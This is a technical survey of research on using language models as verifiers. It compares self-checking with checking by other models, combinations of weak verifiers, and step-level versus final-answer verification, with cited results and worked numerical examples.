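Checking a Sudoku solution should be much easier than producing one, since solving Sudoku on grids of any size is as hard as any problem in NP. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on 4×4 grids. Checking a solution to one of these means confirming that each of the 12 rows, columns and blocks contains the digits 1 to 4 and that the original clues are still in place.

Only the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, gained much from filtering. It raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 8.8% to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% of the puzzles and gained nothing. A verifier that accepted 90% of correct grids and 10% of wrong ones would have raised that figure to about 16%, so the smaller model's low starting accuracy does not explain the failure. It could not reliably apply a simple checking procedure. Song and colleagues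 suspect that the models had seen many examples of checked maths in training but few of checked Sudokus.

For facts, Song and colleagues used 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions collection. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, depending on size, and filtering changed these figures by less than one percentage point. The researchers had expected this because, if a model answers correctly only when it has learned the fact, checking requires the same knowledge and adds little. But their listed trivia results use only the multiple-choice method, the least stable of the three, so they don't show whether reasoning about an answer would have helped.

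### Repeated rounds

A model can also learn from the answers it accepts. Song and colleagues repeatedly had four Qwen-1.5 models answer GSM8K questions and check their answers, then retrained each model on the answers it accepted. The gap between generating and checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. This makes sense because each round trains the generator on the verifier's judgments without adding new information.

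Coverage with a few samples rose over the rounds, but coverage with many samples fell, probably because the model settled on wrong answers it had accepted and so lost some of the rare correct ones. Coverage with many samples did not fall when the researchers instead filtered a 7-billion-parameter model's answers with the answer key, but it did when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as a verifier, since even that larger model accepted some wrong answers.

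### Recognising a fact without recalling it

People often recognise a name they could not have produced. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, looked for the same effect in language models and reached a different conclusion from the trivia experiment. They define the gap differently, as a model's accuracy at judging statements minus its accuracy at recalling the facts. They also supplied the statements themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers.

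To control what the models had seen, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained eight open models on them, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters, with two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. Throughout training, they asked each model to supply the facts and to judge true and false statements about them.

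Every model learned to judge the statements before it could supply the facts. At some points, judgement accuracy was well above chance while recall was still near zero, so lucky guesses cannot explain the difference. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. The gap reopened when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, because recall collapsed while judgement accuracy declined more slowly.

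Training on sentences that changed a fact had a different effect. The models gave the new answer when asked, but they accepted both the old and the new one as true. None of the new sentences had stated that the old answer was wrong. A verifier like this would be unreliable for checking facts that have changed recently.

Davidson and colleagues then tested models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They chose closing values of the S&P 500 share index (heavily covered), scores of NBA basketball games (less covered) and winning lottery numbers (very little covered). The models could both recall and judge heavily covered facts, but could do neither well for rarely covered ones. The gap between recalling and judging was widest for facts with a moderate amount of coverage.

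The size of that gap is easy to misread because a model that guesses is right 50% of the time when judging statements but almost never when supplying an exact score. The last column of the table shows the accuracy a model would reach if it correctly judged every fact it could recall and guessed on the rest. The other figures are averages over the three datasets at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Facts recalled | Statements judged correctly | Recall plus coin flips |
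|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The last two columns nearly match. On average, then, these models show no clear ability to recognise facts that they cannot recall. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap is wider in smaller models, but coin flips alone would produce that pattern, since a model that recalls less has more facts left to guess. (The table omits GPT 5.4 nano, which declined most of the recall questions.)

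Averages can hide a real advantage for checking on facts with moderate coverage. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 supplied the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, so 84% of its judgements were correct. A model that recalled half the scores and guessed at random on the rest would get 75% right. The advantage over that baseline is 9 points, much smaller than the raw gap of 34 points between checking and recall. The estimates have margins of error of five to seven points, so this is fairly good evidence that the model can recognise some scores it can't recall.

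More reasoning did little to help. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, recall stayed at 45%. The model accepted more of the true statements (90% instead of 82%) but also more of the false ones (39% instead of 36%). At either setting, the model's acceptance of a statement multiplied the odds that it was true by about 2.3. Reasoning can help a model work through a calculation, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score.

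Davidson and colleagues suggest that the trivia experiment found no gap because the models had seen those facts often enough to recall them as well as they could judge them. That explanation fits the largest Qwen-2 model better than the smallest, which answered only 6.5% of the questions. The source of the wrong answers may matter more, because a model already treats its own mistakes as plausible and may be less likely to reject them than false statements someone else made up. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-n, and their results do not establish that recognising facts would help a model choose among its own answers.

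### Hidden flaws

People who work on AI alignment have long argued about whether checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking seems easier because people think of problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. Its counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one in a single line, but no procedure can check, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

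Critics of the post replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A user who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or insist on a proof. A strict accept-or-reject verifier takes the same approach, which works only if the generator sometimes writes answers that are clear as well as correct.

The post's defenders replied that a wrong answer can look clear too. Someone hiding a flaw in a program needs only one place to put it, while the person checking has to examine everything. "This program has no security holes" is a claim about every possible input. It resembles the claim that a 3-SAT problem has no solution, for which nobody knows a kind of evidence that is always quick to check. The difficulty can arise even when nobody is hiding anything, because heavy selection also favours answers with flaws that the verifier misses.

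The checking can also be divided. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike accepts that people would struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model, since they already miss many bugs in human code. But if a second model points out possible bugs, a person can confirm each one far more easily than find it. This is the best argument that checking is easier, because it applies even when the whole answer is too large for anyone to check.

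Confirming that ten reported bugs are real does not show that there isn't an eleventh. The process is only as thorough as the model that searches for bugs, and searching is the difficult part. In mathematics, noticing that a proof has skipped a case can take as much insight as handling the case would have. An essay on tax law may contain an error that only someone who knows the law would notice.

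To choose among candidate answers, a verifier only has to reject wrong ones more often than correct ones. Evidence that comes with an answer can make this much easier. A formal proof includes every step that a proof checker needs, and an essay that quotes its sources lets a verifier compare the essay with those sources instead of relying on memory. Davidson and colleagues note that looking facts up avoids some of the weaknesses they found, but the model still has to judge which retrieved sources to believe, and language models are writing more and more of those sources.

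## Should the verifier be a different model from the generator?

A verifier helps only where its errors differ from the generator's. Suppose a model answers 100 tax questions and gets 60 right. Of its 40 wrong answers, 30 rest on an outdated rule from its training data and 10 are arithmetic slips. If the same model checks the answers, it may catch nine of the slips but accept the other one and all 30 answers based on the old rule. Even if it also accepts all 60 correct answers, only 60 of the 91 accepted answers are right, or 66%. If a second model trained on the current rule rejected six correct answers and accepted eight wrong ones, 54 of the 62 answers it accepted would still be right, or 87%.

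Using another model is only one way to make a check more independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also lists hiding the conversation that produced the answer, hiding earlier reviews of the same work, and not making the reviewer subordinate to the generator, since subordination could encourage deference. A fresh conversation with the same model can meet all three conditions, but the model would still have learned the outdated tax rule. A different model might have learned it too, since two developers may train on much the same data.

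### What self-checking can add

Song and colleagues found that some models gained a few points by checking their own answers, even though this adds no outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains such gains as "sharpening", in which self-checking can draw out some of what a model has learned but does not express in a single answer.

A model might write its answer in two pieces, starting with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A it picks evenly among ten endings, so each answer that starts with A has a probability of 6%. After B it chooses one particular ending 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely piece at each step leads to one of the 6% answers. Drawing five complete answers and keeping the one with the highest overall probability finds the 36% answer 89% of the time.

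Finding a model's most likely complete answer can be very hard, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. The model can therefore verify its own output, using that probability as the score. Sharpening shifts the output towards answers with high scores, either by selecting among samples or by retraining. It works only if the model produces the favoured answer at least occasionally. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to one divided by that answer's probability, averaged over prompts.

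Sharpening improves accuracy only if high-scoring answers are more often correct. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and chose the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. In the earlier 2021 Codex experiment, picking the sample with the highest average probability also beat taking a single sample. In the tax example, however, the outdated rule may well produce the most likely answer, and sharpening would then make the model give that wrong answer more consistently.

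Asking a model whether its answer is correct can work better than using its probabilities. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the two methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one). Average log-probability scored about 0.56 for Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, barely better than chance. Asking the same models to verify their answers scored about 0.77 for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger. The benefit was less consistent on another benchmark, and a DeepSeek model similar in size to the larger Qwen judged its own answers poorly.

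### Thirty-seven models as generators and verifiers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of self-checking with checking by other models. It tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, and counted base models as separate families. The nine benchmarks cover school and competition maths (GSM8K and AIME), common sense (CSQA), academic knowledge (GPQA and two parts of MMLU), and generated puzzles (Sudoku, 3-SAT and 4×4 matrix multiplication). Each verifier read a question and a response, reasoned about them, and judged the response correct or incorrect.

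Their main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. In the tax example, the gain is 6 points for self-checking and 27 for the second model. A verifier's accuracy can be misleading. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero. Out of 100 answers from the same generator, a verifier that accepts 72 of the 90 correct ones and 2 of the 10 wrong ones is right only 80% of the time, but 97% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 7 points.

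Lu and colleagues calculate verifier gain over a whole benchmark, which can exaggerate the gain. Suppose a generator always solves one question and never solves another, and the verifier accepts only the answers to the solved one. Precision is 100% and the generator's accuracy is 50%, so the gain is 50 points, but resampling would not improve the result on either question. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of models by letting the generator try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. Verifier gain correlated with the real improvement, and more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This is good evidence that verifier gain can rank pairs of models, but weaker evidence that it predicts the size of the improvement.

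Gains were largest when a model checked answers from a different model family, smaller when it checked answers from its own family, and smallest when it checked its own answers. Models that solved more problems were more accurate verifiers overall. They accepted a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families, but a larger share of those from themselves or their own family. As a result, they gained no more from self-checking than weaker models did.

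This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that self-checking improves with scale. Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier study used older models, and in their own results the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families did gain something from self-checking. The two studies also used different measures. Song and colleagues found the trend in the relative gap, not in the plain gap, and verifier gain is closer to the plain gap.

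To find out why models from the same family make poor verifiers for each other, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose when the two models came from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

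### What reasoning training changes

Lu and colleagues also compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with versions trained for reasoning. The training improved problem-solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Both families became better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own, because they accepted more of their own wrong answers. Both changes were larger for Qwen3.

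Their explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check repeats what they have just done. At least one phrase such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The two families that checked themselves frequently also gained least from an extra check.

This is a correlation across four model families that differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. The explanation also doesn't account for the paper's own result for Qwen2.5, where training reduced the gain from self-checking too, although the model's outputs almost never contain such phrases. Switching the habit on and off in a single model would be a better test.

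### Which tasks benefit

Checking helped more with AIME, GSM8K, 3-SAT and Sudoku than with CSQA, GPQA, both parts of MMLU, and matrix multiplication. Self-checking added little on any of these tasks. When a different model did the checking, gains tended to be higher on tasks that the generators solved more often.

Like Song and colleagues, Lu and colleagues attribute the low gains on factual questions to the knowledge that checking requires. They add that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product. Large products can be checked faster by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and comparing the results, but for 4×4 matrices this takes 48 multiplications instead of 64, so it hardly helps. The puzzles in their study were small, with at most 12 empty cells in a Sudoku and eight variables in a 3-SAT problem, so the results are weak evidence about puzzles that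 are hard to solve but still easy to check.

### Difference or strength?

A comparison of averages cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one. When a strong model checks answers from other families, those answers come from many weaker models, which make errors that are easier to spot and have more room to improve than the strong model itself. The study also treats DeepSeek and Qwen as separate families, even though its four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the outputs of its larger R1 model.

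*Verification Mirage* (2026) controls for most of this. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, in fresh conversations that didn't identify which model had written each answer. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each generator's errors were to catch. A verifier was still more likely to accept a wrong answer that it had written itself. The study covers only one field, but it is the best evidence here that models are especially prone to accept their own mistakes.

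Results with the generator held fixed also suggest that a different model makes a better verifier. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question and then chose among them by checking its own work. On all four benchmarks, its accuracy was within one point of what it would have scored by submitting its first answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used the more recent DeepSeek-V3.2 as the generator. A consensus of models from other families beat DeepSeek's own choices by 1 to 20 points on six of seven benchmarks and tied on the other. However, the consensus used several models and the self-check used one, so the number of models may explain some of the gain.

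A strong model can judge its own answers fairly well. In *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.801 when judging its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.645 on theirs. When GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers, the combined figure was 0.821. Checking by another model beat self-checking for every generator in the study, but much of the benefit for the weaker generators may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better verifier.

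A different model of similar strength may add nothing. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared how well the generator's own uncertainty and scores from a second model's probabilities distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The last two columns of the table give areas under the ROC curve, using the better of the two second-model scores in each row.

| Generator (accuracy) | Second model (accuracy) | Generator's own uncertainty | Second model |
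|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (39%) | Mistral-7B (66%) | 0.774 | 0.883 |
| OLMo-7B (39%) | Qwen-7B (59%) | 0.774 | 0.849 |
| OLMo-7B (39%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.774 | 0.807 |
| Qwen-7B (59%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.823 | 0.748 |
| Qwen-7B (59%) | Mistral-7B (66%) | 0.823 | 0.703 |
| Mistral-7B (66%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.851 | 0.747 |

The second model did better than the generator's own uncertainty only when it was at least 20 points more accurate than the generator. When the two models were similarly accurate, the generator's uncertainty worked better. The models were small, and none gave a reasoned verdict, so the 20-point margin may not apply to other verifiers.

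The developer's name is also a poor guide to which models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) predicted that language-model judges from the same family would share more errors than judges from different families, but found this on only one dataset and not in general. Two Qwen judges that differed only in training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore reduced the overlap in errors but left most of it. Ten judges in that study were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about two. Testing a verifier on graded answers from the generator shows more directly how many of the generator's errors it would accept.

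### When a weak verifier is enough

*Variation in Verification* examines model strength and problem difficulty rather than model family. Its models answered 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and judged answers to them. The study defines a problem's difficulty by how often a range of models solve it.

Verifiers rejected correct answers more often on hard problems, probably because they often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught.

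The generator's strength mattered far more for catching errors. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Alibaba developed both Qwen models, so their similarity may explain part of that drop, but nearly every verifier showed the same pattern.

A verifier's own problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where better solvers gave steadily better verdicts. On hard maths problems, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at around 65%. On easy problems, models that solved nearly everything could still differ considerably as verifiers.

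A cheap verifier can sometimes replace an expensive one. In the study, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o gave similar gains as verifiers on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators. Verification also helped least in those cases, with gains of 10 points or less from either verifier at both ends of the difficulty range. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on medium problems with weak or medium-strength generators.

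A good verifier can also make up for a smaller generator. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed the 27-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Across whole subject areas, filtering closed more than 30% of the gap for most pairs of models.

### Combining many weak verifiers

If every available verifier is unreliable, a weighted combination of them may still work well. One example is Saad-Falcon and colleagues' Weaver, the combination of 33 reward models and prompted judges that did so well on the MATH subset. Weighting matters because the verifiers vary widely in quality. Weights learned from correct labels for every answer beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but weights learned from only 1% of the labels did much worse.

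Weaver instead estimates most of what it needs from how often the verifiers agree. It first converts every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and then to an accept-or-reject vote. It uses a labeled sample of about 1% of the questions to set the cut-off and roughly estimate the share of correct answers. Weaver then discards verifiers that accept or reject suspiciously often given that share.

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and three verifiers make independent errors, equally often on correct and wrong answers. Let e be a verifier's accuracy doubled, minus 1, so that e is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect verifier. Two verifiers then agree with probability

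(1 + e₁e₂)/2

If verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, the products are e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.16 and e₂e₃ = 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ = 0.8 and verifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for verifier 2 and 60% for verifier 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would also fit these figures, so we have to assume that most verifiers are right more than half the time. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of each verdict: an acceptance by the best verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, and an acceptance by the worst multiplies them by only 1.5.

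Shared errors can make this calculation wrong. Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 are identical copies that are right 70% of the time, and verifier 3 is independent and right 80% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with verifier 3 on 62% of answers. The formula then rates the copies as 100% accurate and verifier 3 as 62% accurate. Weaver fits all pairs of verifiers together, so one pair of copies would distort the estimates less, but widespread overlap in errors would still be counted as accuracy. Iyengar examined the judges' verdicts in the released data and found that a third of the wrong answers on the MATH subset were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Independent errors at the same average rate would produce about half that share.

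Even so, Weaver's reported results are strong. On average across four benchmarks, Llama's first answer was right 68.4% of the time, a majority vote of 100 answers was right 72.2% of the time, and Weaver was right 87.7% of the time. Coverage was 91.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored slightly lower than Weaver, at 86.7% with one attempt.

Running dozens of large verifiers on 100 answers uses far more computation than writing the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single verifier with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for checking by up to 99.97%, or about 97% when the compute for writing the answers is included. They trained it on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so using it on a new kind of task would probably require running the full set of verifiers again to produce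 training data.

Iyengar's reanalysis found more mixed results. With 4 to 64 candidates per question, judges selected a correct answer about 81% of the time on the MATH subset, compared with Weaver's 86–93%. On GPQA, however, a single judge call per candidate gave 46–49%, compared with Weaver's 43%. Weaver's accuracy on GPQA seems to depend heavily on its set-up. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' own tests, keeping the poor verifiers in the pool lowered GPQA accuracy from 72.7% to 52.0%, and so did using a cut-off of 0.5 for every verifier.

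## Is it better to check each step or only the final answer?

A final-answer check can be very reliable, but it can't be used until the generator has finished. A step check can stop a bad attempt after one line, which saves a lot of computation on long problems, but it has to be right many times in a row. In 2023, step checks looked clearly better for maths. Later work found that they lose much of their advantage when solutions are long, when the subject isn't maths, or when the step labels are cheap.

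An outcome verifier gives one judgement of a finished answer, while a process verifier judges each step or partial answer. Most trained outcome verifiers still read the whole solution, including the reasoning, though simpler checks, such as comparison with an answer key, use only the last line.

### How developers train each kind

Outcome labels, which Cobbe and colleagues used in 2021, are the easiest to produce because a program can generate them from an answer key. But they count a solution as right even if it reached the answer by luck, and they don't show where the mistake is in a wrong solution.

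People can label the steps instead. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that someone would have to undo to reach the solution. Earlier steps count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. The annotators need to be able to follow the maths.

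A third method estimates a label for each step by having the generator finish the solution several times from that point. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a label of 0.75. This needs only an answer key, but it measures the generator's chance of success after the step, not whether the step is correct. A correct first step on a very hard problem may get a label of zero, and an error that the generator usually corrects later may get a high one. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids sampling continuations by training an outcome verifier to score partial solutions, then marking the first step at which the score drops sharply.

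In maths, automatic labels can be good enough to replace human ones. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used process verifiers to weight a vote among 64 solutions from Google's Gemini Pro. The vote solved 69.4% of a 500-problem subset of MATH when the verifier was trained on the paper's own automatic labels, and 67.2% when it was trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier automatic set. Training on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels, also gave a lower score than training on the paper's labels, though PRM800K may have been at a disadvantage because its labels describe another model's solutions.

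Either kind of verifier can output a score directly or write out its reasoning first. To train verifiers that reason first, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write critiques of solutions and keeps those whose verdicts match the known labels. The verifier then learns to write similar critiques. Its score for a new solution is the average probability it gives to the verdict "Yes" across several critiques.

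### From step scores to one choice

To choose among finished solutions, a system has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. If each score is the probability that a step is right given the earlier ones, their product is the probability that the whole solution is right. Another option is to use the minimum, which is the score of the weakest step. The two methods can rank solutions differently. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.70 have a higher product, 0.64, but a lower minimum, 0.70.

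*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared ways of turning step scores into a score for the whole solution, using best-of-8 on 23 sets of maths problems. Using only the last step's score worked about as well as taking the minimum, average or product of all the step scores, with accuracy between 72.0% and 72.7%. The sum, which favours long solutions, gave 67.6%, and the maximum, which ignores mistakes, gave 68.8%.

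A process verifier can also steer the generator before a solution is finished. Greedy search samples several possible next steps, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once, so a step that doesn't score highest at first can still be part of the final solution. Monte Carlo tree search finishes solutions from various branching points and focuses later attempts on the branches whose finished solutions scored well.

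### Ten steps, each right half the time

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the generator gets each one right half the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. On average, one attempt in 1,024 (2^10) is correct. If a perfect verifier checks only the final answer, the generator needs an average of 1,024 complete attempts, or 10,240 steps. If the verifier checks each step, the generator can redo a wrong step immediately, so it needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 steps in all.

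*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result. For a D-step answer, checking only the final answer requires generating 2^D × D steps, while checking each step requires generating 2D. At 20 steps, that is about 21 million generated steps compared with 40.

If the step verifier makes mistakes, accepting 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, then an accepted step is right 90% of the time, and all ten are right only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The table shows the chance that an accepted solution is entirely correct, for verifiers that accept 90% of correct steps or answers.

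| Steps | Step check, FPR 0.01 | Step check, FPR 0.1 | Final check, FPR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 80% | 12% | <0.001% |
| 50 | 58% | 0.5% | <0.001% |

At equal error rates, the step check is far better because it multiplies the odds of being right by nine at every step, while the final check does so only once. In practice, the choice is often between an unreliable step check and a nearly perfect final one, such as a good test suite. The two work well together. If the unreliable step check guides each attempt and a perfect final check decides whether to accept it, the system needs about three attempts, or 57 steps, instead of 10,240 steps with the final check alone.

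False rejections also accumulate when a process verifier judges finished solutions and rejects any with a bad step. If it accepts 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, it passes a flawless ten-step solution 35% of the time and a flawless 30-step solution only 4% of the time. A two-step solution whose second step is wrong passes 9% of the time, more often than the flawless 30-step one. Lee and colleagues also found, in theory and in experiments, that combining step scores compounds errors as the reasoning gets longer.

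### What a perfect step check would have to know

Botta and colleagues' process verifier applies a demanding test: it accepts a partial answer only if it can be extended to a valid complete one. They use the knapsack problem to prove that such a verifier can make an intractable task easy. The goal in this problem is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Finding such a selection is as hard as any problem in NP, but checking a finished one only requires adding up its numbers.

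For example, a generator might have to choose numbers from 3, 5, 8 and 13 that add up to 16, deciding on each number in turn. It might start by leaving out the 3. No selection from 5, 8 and 13 adds up to 16, so the perfect verifier rejects that decision before the generator explores any further choices. With this help, the generator needs at most two checks per number.

But the verifier can reject that decision only by working out that the remaining numbers cannot reach 16, which is itself a knapsack problem. The verifier now has to do the hard part of the task. The theorem shows how valuable a good verifier of partial answers would be, but not that anyone can build one. For many tasks, developers have to train an approximate verifier instead.

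### Small errors and backtracking

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how the errors of such an approximate verifier can grow. In its first example, a generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is acceptable. The aim is to sample acceptable strings evenly, so *a* and *b* should be equally common. Suppose the verifier's scores are exact, except that it overrates every partial string ending in *a* by 10%. Step-by-step sampling then picks *a* 52.4% of the time. This bias would be hard to notice in ten letters, but 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 *a*'s, almost five standard deviations more than even sampling gives. The strings are still correct, since none contains a *c*, but they are less varied than they should be.

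In their second example, quality suffers too. The verifier's scores are accurate but arrive one step late, so the score of a partial answer ignores the step just taken. Every candidate for the next step gets the same score, and the search has no basis for choosing among them. The score after the following step does show whether the choice was good, so a method that can undo steps can use it to go back and correct a bad one.

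VGB moves randomly between partial answers and can go back as well as forward. The weight for going back is the current partial answer's score. The weight for each possible next step is the generator's probability for that step times the score of the resulting answer. With exact scores, the forward weights add up to the current score, so VGB is equally likely to move back or forward. If a partial answer scores 0.8 but its continuations average only 0.1, VGB goes back 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the time when it moves.

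Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors no longer build up with length if every score is within a constant factor of its true value and the finished answer can be checked perfectly. The computation then grows roughly as the cube of the number of steps, or as the square with a refinement, instead of exponentially. Without a perfect final check, the guarantee is weaker.

The experiments are less striking than the theorem. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB got about a quarter closer to the right mix of lengths than step-by-step sampling did, but the two methods did not clearly differ on two other measures. Most of the gains in the study also required extra computation.

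### Step-guided search on maths problems

For ordinary maths problems, searching with a trained process verifier has not clearly beaten writing several solutions and picking one. Cinquin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model as the generator, paired with the process verifier its developers had trained for it.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coverage with 8 solutions | 79.8% |
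| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |

Greedy search did significantly worse than best-of-8. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did about as well as best-of-8 but generated considerably more text. Giving greedy search more candidates per step did not help, as one would expect if the verifier's scores for intermediate steps were unreliable.

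Cinquin and colleagues also found that the scores' correlation with final correctness fell from about 0.5 near the end of a solution to about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since a partial solution can be correct so far and still go wrong later. The gap between best-of-8 and coverage is better evidence against the verifier, because it arises when the verifier scores an incorrect solution above a correct one. The study covers only one generator and one verifier, so a more accurate process verifier might change the result.

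### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

The first large comparison found little difference in how often the final answers were right. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One version of the generator learned by imitating human-written solutions, and another learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer. Each wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a verifier's scores. People then checked solutions with correct final answers for reasoning errors.

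| Generator learned from | Selection | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The large difference in reasoning errors comes from how the generator learned. In one solution, a generator that had learned from correct final answers doubled a daily total because "there are 2 days in a day", and still got the right number. The last two rows compare the verifiers directly. They differ by less than a point on both measures, well within the disagreement between the human raters.

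A year later, Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported clearly better results with step labels. Using the harder MATH problems, they trained a process verifier on the step labels in PRM800K and an outcome verifier on 100 solutions per problem. Each verifier then chose one of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process verifier chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome verifier and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process verifier's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the process verifier scored 72.9% and the outcome verifier 63.8%.

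The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, controlled test. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using the large process verifier in place of human annotators. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large verifier came second, ahead of labels based on the answer key, probably because the large verifier rejected some right answers with wrong reasoning. Step labelling was also about 2.6 times as data-efficient when the labelled solutions were mainly convincing wrong ones rather than random ones.

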